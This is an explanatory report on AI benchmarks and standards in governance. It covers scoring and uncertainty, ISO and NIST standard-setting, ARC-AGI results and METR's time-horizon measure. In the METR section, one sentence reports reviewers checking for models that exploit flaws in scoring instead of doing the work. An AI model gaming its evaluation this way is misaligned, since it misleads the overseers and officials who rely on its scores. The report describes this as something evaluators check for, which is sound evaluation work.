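# Why AI standards and benchmarks matter for governance

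## What benchmarks and standards are, and what governance uses them for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many parties use to compare AI systems. A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets common terms, requirements or procedures. Anyone with a set of questions can publish a benchmark, but a standard has to pass a committee and a vote. People often use the two words interchangeably despite this difference. Both come from science and engineering rather than law, but governments, companies and buyers now rely on them when deciding whether to release, buy or restrict an AI system.

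### From one answer to a published score

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition common in the research literature, in which a benchmark is a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted as a "shared framework for the comparison of methods". A company's private test of its own chatbot may have a dataset and a metric, but it isn't a benchmark under this definition because nobody else reports results on it. It is an evaluation, the wider term for any structured test of an AI system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, instead uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests and notes that others call the same thing a benchmark.

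GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) separates what the benchmark is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (short written answers to word problems) and the metric (an exact match with the answer key). Suppose a question of this type reads, "A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 17. How many pencils are left?" The evaluator puts the question in a prompt, which might ask for the final answer as a number, and chooses settings such as how much reasoning the model may do first. The model produces a few lines of working and then "43". A script extracts the number, compares it with the key and awards a point. A strict script would give no point if the reply ended in "forty-three" instead. When a question has no single right answer, a second language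 model often marks the response against a written rubric, and people should check a sample of its marks.

Models answer differently from one run to the next, so careful evaluators ask each question more than once. If the model gets the pencil question right in three tries out of four, its average score on that question is 0.75. Under a rule called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k tries succeeds, the same four answers score 1. The evaluator then averages over all the questions, and the uncertainty in that average depends on the number of questions. With 200 questions and 80% of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, if one treats the questions as a random sample. A 95% interval then runs from about 74% to 86%, which includes a rival model's score of 83%.

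Published scores often come without such an interval. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The US standards agency, NIST, has since tested a family of statistical models for estimating uncertainty on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, in its report AI 800-3. In many cases, these statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods do.

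### What makes a document a standard

Croatia's standards institute, HZN, gives the international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose Circular A-119 tells federal agencies how to use standards, counts definitions of terms, management practices and test methods as standards. In AI, these serve quite different purposes.

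A vocabulary standard defines terms, so that a developer and a regulator mean the same thing by "incident". A management standard describes a process for an organisation to follow. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to show, among other things, that it can evaluate and reduce risks and that it documents its data well. Independent auditors can check whether an organisation meets these requirements. Certification gives buyers information about the company, but it doesn't include a score for any model.

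A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, which makes it the kind of standard closest to a benchmark. A standards body could in principle agree on a dataset, settings and scoring method, and publish them all. For AI, this work is still at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft of voluntary practices for running benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The vocabulary is also unsettled. In August, NIST was still inviting views on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" of AI should mean, through its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

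Several bodies write these documents. ISO and IEC work worldwide through national members and publish their AI standards jointly. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards for the high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act. NIST, a US government agency, issues its own guidance and takes part in standards work at other bodies.

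Standards are voluntary by default and gain force when a law cites them or a customer writes them into a contract. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in procurement and regulation instead of standards written just for government, unless that would conflict with law or be impractical. An agency that departs from the rule must report why. A supplier that ignores a voluntary standard can therefore lose a federal contract. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) suggests that governments could also accept conformity with a standard as sufficient to meet a legal requirement. The chamber is a business lobby, and companies that would have to comply also help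 write the standards, so it has an interest in this approach.

### The jobs they do

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings for the European Commission's research centre. They describe benchmarks as increasingly prominent in regulation. Benchmarks also have uses outside regulation.

A benchmark can give researchers a shared goal. According to Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for policymakers and journalists, a benchmark for modelling protein structure inspired the creation of AlphaFold, the AI system that greatly improved such predictions. A benchmark can also give people who disagree about AI's impact, such as on jobs or security, a common measurement to argue from. If a developer claims that its model equals the best in the world, others can check by testing both models on the same questions. Governments and developers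 can also tie a decision in advance to a particular benchmark result. Developers have done this with if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

One test will rarely suit all of these uses. A test that serves as a goal should be well beyond what current systems can do. A test for checking claims should use questions that neither developer has seen, and one used in an argument about jobs needs some link between its scores and paid work. A test that triggers protections has to be accurate around one particular level of ability, because an error there can delay the protections or lead a developer to hold back a harmless model.

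Standards also help people in different organizations share information about AI systems. The International Chamber of Commerce points out that these systems are often assembled from parts made by different companies in different countries. If everyone who builds or deploys a system uses the same vocabulary for risk, staff at a hospital can understand a weakness as the developer described it during design three years earlier. A common form for incident reports lets investigators compare and count incidents across companies.

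### What a score depends on

A score of 40% is hard to interpret by itself. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing gets 25%. A model that scores 40% has done very well if specialists score 35%, but badly if they score 90%. The result a score is compared with is called its baseline. It may come from human experts or an earlier model. When the concern is misuse, it may come from a person who has only a search engine, to show how much the model adds. About a third of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included a comparison with people.

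Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the score. A model trained on the pencil problem can produce 43 without doing any arithmetic, and may get the answer wrong when 17 is changed to 19. The obvious remedy is a held-out test, whose questions stay private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a testing programme called AITE on this principle in July 2026. But keeping questions private makes it harder for outside researchers to find errors in them. Because researchers could read the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular graduate-level set, they found that about 30% of those in biology and chemistry had wrong or unsupportable answers. Aspen Digital uses this case as a warning about data quality.

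A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. For example, if three models score 97%, 98% and 98% on a test with errors in 2% of its answer key, their ranking is almost no evidence of which is more capable. Buyers can still use a saturated benchmark to rule out weak models, but it no longer gives developers a goal.

The most fundamental difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can do harder arithmetic. Poor construct validity can have medical consequences. Aspen Digital notes that many AI models for dermatology score well on a standard collection of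 skin images, but when researchers tested popular models on a benchmark that reports results by skin tone, performance dropped significantly on darker skin.

In the same review, 78% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are somewhat uncertain. The review covers papers from six academic conferences, which leaves out tests that companies publish on their own sites, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The general pattern would still hold if a fair number of papers were miscoded.

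Finally, elicitation means using prompts, tools or settings to get a model's best performance. A model that gets half of a set of mathematics problems right when it must answer quickly might get 70% with more time to reason. If evaluators stopped at the first figure, a safety measure triggered by a score of 60% would not take effect. Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use to calculate it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to tune on one part of the questions and keep another part, typically 20–30%, for the final score. Using identical prompts to compare two models can also be unfair, because the prompts may suit one model better.

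### Borrowed authority

It matters who makes the many choices behind a single number. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies have been claiming an authority their tests have not earned. They say people trust standards because experts and affected parties have deliberated over them. In other industries, evaluations check products against an existing standard, but in AI the evaluations came first, and companies describe them in the language of standards. Whoever writes a test of fairness, for example, then starts to look like an authority on fairness. As a result, decisions shift from regulators and specialists in civil rights or consumer protection towards the companies that sell the models.

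A formal standard goes through more procedural checks than a company's own benchmark has to. At ISO, a committee revises its drafts until it reaches consensus on the technical content. ISO explains that the draft then goes to all national members for three months of comment and voting, and needs a two-thirds majority. The ISO/IEC Directives, as reproduced by Metanorma, allow national bodies to appeal decisions at several stages. OMB sets five conditions for a consensus body: openness to interested parties, balance among them, due process, an appeals procedure, and general agreement without requiring unanimity. A company's own benchmark doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. The company can choose the questions, decide which answers are correct and publish when it likes, and a rival who thinks the test is unfair can object publicly but has no guaranteed right of appeal.

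The procedural half of the argument is sound, but the half about language is less well supported. Abdu and Jacobs quote no company calling a particular benchmark a standard. OpenAI comes closest when it writes of "creating industry-wide standards to protect children", but it names no test. Their clearest example of someone treating benchmarks and standards as the same thing comes from a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, which moves from its benchmarks to the importance of setting "AI measurement standards". They do show that firms present tests of their own making as evidence of safety, which is worrying whatever the firms call those tests.

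Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that formal standard-setting has flaws too. Powerful firms have pushed for complicated standards to burden competitors, and from about the 1980s small consortia of companies set standards faster by skipping wider deliberation. The formal process is also slow, so a benchmark could saturate before an equivalent standard passed its ballot. Abdu and Jacobs propose that an agreed standard should come before the evaluation, and that the public interest should be represented in making both. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve these problems alone.

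People can also come to trust a benchmark if anyone can rerun it and look for faults. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks on this and other qualities, using 46 criteria that covered design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They scored each criterion 0, 5, 10 or 15, and counted an average of 10 as reasonably good. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which nearly every developer reported results at the time, came last with 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. Developers published results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK government's testing software included both. The benchmarks were generally designed decently but implemented poorly. Of the 24, 17 came without easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their original results, and 14 had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any statement of statistical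 uncertainty.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their grades have limits. Every criterion has equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as involving domain experts. The framework also does not try to judge construct validity, because that would require specialists in each field. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief on the same work, urges policymakers to encourage anyone who relies on a benchmark to state its quality clearly. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) reports a similar recommendation, that policymakers help assess which benchmarks can be trusted.

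## ARC-AGI: a benchmark as a shared goal

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs prize competitions on the benchmarks and publishes scores for commercial models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The designers look for puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, so that researchers can work on closing the gap.

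### From coloured grids to games without rules

In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one task in which the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into its matching hole. The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world. In the 2020 competition on the first version, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. The second version, released in March 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle, which makes such a search less useful.

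The third version, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

Scores on the third version depend on how many moves a model makes. The score for each level is (h/a)², capped slightly above 100%, where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the model made. When the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. *Transforming Integer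 Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that time spent thinking between moves does not lower the score.

### What "humans score 100%" means

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles in supervised sessions, with a $5 bonus for each correct answer. It kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which is the sense in which people "solve 100%" of the test. Averaged over the final puzzles, about 75% of attempts succeeded.

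The third version has a similar baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 486 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game without instructions. A game qualified if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the designers ranked the people who had completed it by number of moves and used the upper-median performer as the baseline, for example the third of five. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so it is harder to match than an average of everyone who tried. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 100% has done much better than a typical tester.

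### Keeping the questions hidden

The foundation divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can see the public set. The semi-private set is for commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the questions leak. The fully private set is for the competition, where entries run without internet access.

On ARC-AGI-2, the designers matched the three sets of puzzles so closely that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. They stopped matching the sets in ARC-AGI-3, where the 25 public games are easy demonstrations and the 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games are harder and mostly work differently. The foundation had come to believe that leading models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles. It cited reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colours ARC assigns to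 each digit, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model could have learned the colours from the public puzzles, so its use of them isn't evidence that the hidden puzzles had leaked. But if the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, training on millions of imitations can raise a model's score without any leak.

### Eighteen months of scores

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treated scores below 5% as noise. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 several models passed 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on 17 November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

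Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster, but they depend heavily on the scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a harness), the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. In the Standard setup, every model gets the same minimal scaffold and keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

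| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The range for Fable 5.2 comes from two reports. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% in its account of the results that the foundation published on 4 December.

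### Has anyone solved it?

If a ministry had planned in spring 2026 to review its AI policy once a model "solves ARC-AGI-3", its officials could argue for months about whether that condition had been met. A milestone is supposed to prevent such arguments. With the Provider Adapter, a model met the condition in September, or in November if only a perfect score counts. In the Standard setup, no model has met it yet, and Claude leads rather than Astra. In the competition, the best entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

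ARC Prize considers the test beaten when an AI matches human efficiency in moves, averaged over all the private games. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra had therefore passed the human mark, at least on the semi-private games.

The higher figure depends a great deal on the model as well as the software, although Constantin (2026) credits only the software in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test of much the same memory settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra later scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which are harder, so most of the climb from 38% must have come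 from the newer model.

Both setups measure something useful. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The foundation also had reason to distrust scaffolds tailored to particular games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter is more general, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products. Governments should use the Provider Adapter score to assess what deployed systems can do and the Standard score to rank developers.

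The ministry would also have faced a rule change after it wrote the plan. In March the foundation said that its official leaderboard would report scores without a scaffold. Since September it has reported scores both with and without one. A usable milestone therefore has to specify the setup, the question set, the score, who runs the test and what happens if the rules change.

It may also need a limit on cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Anyone using the score to predict when AI will replace paid work would want to know about this difference.

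### What a shared goal offers a government

ARC Prize made the case for benchmarks in public policy in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Its *Benchmarks Matter* makes three recommendations. The United States should lead the writing of global AI standards. It should set up a benchmarking hub, in NIST or another agency, to maintain a set of important benchmarks and report regularly to policymakers. And it should work with outside organisations that already build benchmarks instead of starting from scratch. ARC Prize builds benchmarks itself, so it stood to gain from the last proposal. It also takes money from companies whose models it ranks. In November 2025, it announced that five AI labs were sponsoring it and that a panel of outside academics would audit its testing.

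Even so, the advice has a sound basis. Without a common test, an official who asks whether AI is improving quickly gets a different answer from every company. ARC-AGI-2 provides a public series of dated scores on the same hidden questions. The US government has since used it to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The competition also shows how quickly a capability becomes possible with little computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source model that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. Commercial models had first passed 90% about five months earlier. Frieder designed the system for this test, so the result doesn't mean that open models are five months behind in general, but it does suggest that a policy that relies on only a few companies having a given ability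 may not work for long.

### The case against

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that a shared goal harms some people. Labs that top a leaderboard win citations, customers and public trust, so researchers work on what the leaderboard scores. The designers of a popular benchmark therefore influence what a whole field works on, and the companies with the most computing power collect most of the rewards. Work on less widely spoken languages, or on harms that are hard to count, looks marginal because no prominent score reflects it. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to call this a structural injustice. It can arise without anyone intending harm, but they consider it avoidable because powerful companies could change the system and have not done so.

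They also argue that benchmarks turn their makers' choices into accepted truth. Their example is Perspective API, an automated tool for scoring toxic language. Researchers used it in a popular benchmark, and its scores became the accepted measure of toxicity despite known biases.

ARC-AGI fits much of this description. The declared purpose of its competition is to steer research, and signs that Gemini had trained on ARC material suggest that the benchmark influences companies too. The foundation itself calls its choice to score intelligence by the number of moves "opinionated". There is even disagreement about which ability the games test. The foundation says that models are not held back by reading the grid, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend on perception, not planning. In its advice to the White House, the foundation wrote that benchmarks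 "build ground truth about model capabilities", which is close to the attitude that worries Branford and Kraft.

The best reply is that a public test can also help outsiders. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network, an approach that most of the field has abandoned. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per task. The score is low by current standards but comparable with the leading competition entries of 2025, and combining the program with that year's winning system gave 31.53%. Without a common test, few people would have had a reason to take the idea seriously. Competition winners also have to publish their code, so others can build on it.

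Branford and Kraft could answer that Case and Danger were listened to only because they produced a score, and that a researcher who studies how people experience an AI system can't do that. That seems right, but Branford and Kraft also accept that science needs some shared standards, and their own proposal, local evaluations designed for particular uses and open to public challenge, can't replace them. A hospital should test a diagnostic system on its own patients and ignore ARC-AGI, but a government can't use the hospital's results to judge whether AI in general is advancing faster than it did last year. The objection is a good reason not to fund or regulate AI on the basis of one benchmark, but a weaker reason to give up shared benchmarks.

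### A milestone that lasts eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in under six months, and to a perfect score in less than eight. The foundation's staff had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person, but Astra did not. When a prediction made on a known date fails this clearly, it is useful to a government because it shows that even the specialists who designed the test underestimated the pace of AI progress.

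The test was much less useful as a signal to start preparing. The best listed score in the Standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about eight weeks, less time than ISO's ballot on a draft standard takes. The scoring formula makes such jumps more likely, because a model that needs three times as many moves as the baseline scores only 11%, but scores 100% once it matches the baseline. A ministry that had waited for a score of 50% before drafting anything would have had almost no time to prepare. Such milestones are useful only if officials have already decided what they will do when a model reaches them.

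A perfect score also doesn't establish that a system is AGI. ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of invention, in early 2027. A harder version gives researchers a new goal but also a new scale, and nobody can say how 20% on the fourth version compares with 95% on the second. Governments that want to follow progress over several years need a measure with no maximum score, such as the length of the tasks models can complete.

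## METR's time horizon: a common measure for discussing AI's effects

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizon has no maximum because testers can always add longer tasks. METR introduced it in March 2025, and people who disagree about AI's effects on jobs or on AI research itself now often use it in their arguments.

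### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A medium task, which takes about an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

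The people METR hired had about five years of relevant experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

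Next, a model running in a scaffold attempts each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, the model must reach a level that represents human performance to succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, in which the model gets six attempts per task and reviewers look for cases where it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

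Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the length of the task in human time. The model's 50% horizon is h, and β describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR knows t and the results of the attempts, and finds the h and β that fit them best. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from 16 hours to 32.

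A hypothetical model with h = 8 hours and β = 0.6 has about an 86% chance of completing a one-hour task, which is three halvings below the horizon, so P = σ(0.6 × 3) = σ(1.8). A 32-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so P = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The model's 80% horizon is the t at which P = σ(1.39) = 80%, which is about 1.6 hours, a fifth of the 8-hour headline figure. If the curve held for tasks that short, the 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes.

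An eight-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every eight-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

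### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds, while the best models of March 2025 reached about an hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). If that continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress since 2024 looked faster, which would bring the date forward, but the evidence for this came from only seven models.

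The tasks soon became too easy. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours on this set was unreliable.

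Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks in METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

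The one-hour and 27-hour horizons were measured on different tasks, so the rise between them is only a rough guide to how much models improved. Even so, at the original rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only seven or eight hours by November 2026. At the newer rate, models would pass 167 hours around September 2027, earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave.

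Individual forecasts have also lagged behind progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she considered that much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure is close to her January prediction, although that prediction was for easier tasks.

### Why officials quote hours

A percentage score means little to an official without a baseline. A labour minister who hears that a model completes half of the software tasks that take a professional two hours can compare the model with people directly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different tasks. Measuring tasks in human time also allows GPT-2 and a 2026 model to appear on one chart, which few benchmarks can do because the older model would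 score zero or the newer one close to 100%.

A doubling time is also useful for planning. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they could grow about a hundredfold in the two years it might take to draft and pass a law.

Official and company documents now use the measure. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on AI's capabilities and risks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2025 to assess the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. METR published the model's time horizon that August. More recently, OpenAI and Google have released data on how AI performs on their own employees' tasks. Google's data are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026),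 the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses these data to compare time horizons on real work with METR's.

The chart also has a large audience outside government. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calling the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. People who post the chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a much stronger claim than METR makes.

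### From hours to jobs

METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. One reason is that the people it times know little about the project beforehand, so they resemble a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by having people fix issues in METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. If a contractor needs eight hours for a repair, an experienced employee might need less than two. A company that expects a model with an eight-hour horizon to replace a full day of that employee's work is therefore likely to be disappointed.

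The tasks also come from a narrow part of the economy. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks could have a horizon of only a few minutes on some office tasks.

METR's standard tasks also differ from real work in how they are scored. A program can check them, whereas an employer also cares whether code is easy to maintain or a report is useful to its readers. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues had already rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on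 more and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it.

Time horizons also depend on how reliable the model must be. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and many jobs, such as payroll, need far better than 80% reliability. METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. In a January 2026 note, it estimated that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

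Direct tests on real work support this caution. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. OpenAI also acknowledged in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

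Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports Naam's estimate that the horizon on real tasks, at 80% success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that METR's measure would give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, for the same models. He got the longer figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, so the conversion could explain part of the gap. Another part could come from whose working time is used to measure the length of a task. If OpenAI and Google used the time of employees who know the code, the difference that Kwa and colleagues found between maintainers and contractors would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a gap of two to eight times.

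For policy, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail the benchmark by about 18 months, and a ministry planning retraining programmes would have little time to prepare. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. Epoch AI has also found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks.

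Naam may well be right, but his evidence for a widening gap covers four months at one company. Employees also tend to hand over harder work as models improve, which would lower success rates even if the models were getting better at every task. The messiness results in the original study count against a widening gap, although those tasks were much tidier than most jobs. Regular figures from several companies that all time people the same way would do more to settle the question than extending the benchmark again.

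### From hours to AI research

METR chose software and machine-learning tasks partly because it wants to know whether AI can speed up AI research. Some developers have set capability thresholds for this. Here the tasks are much closer to that work, since AI researchers write a lot of code. But researchers also choose which questions to study and judge whether an experiment was worthwhile, and no program can check these decisions.

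The November report therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff assessed whether they would be useful. None of the evaluations was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks but told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

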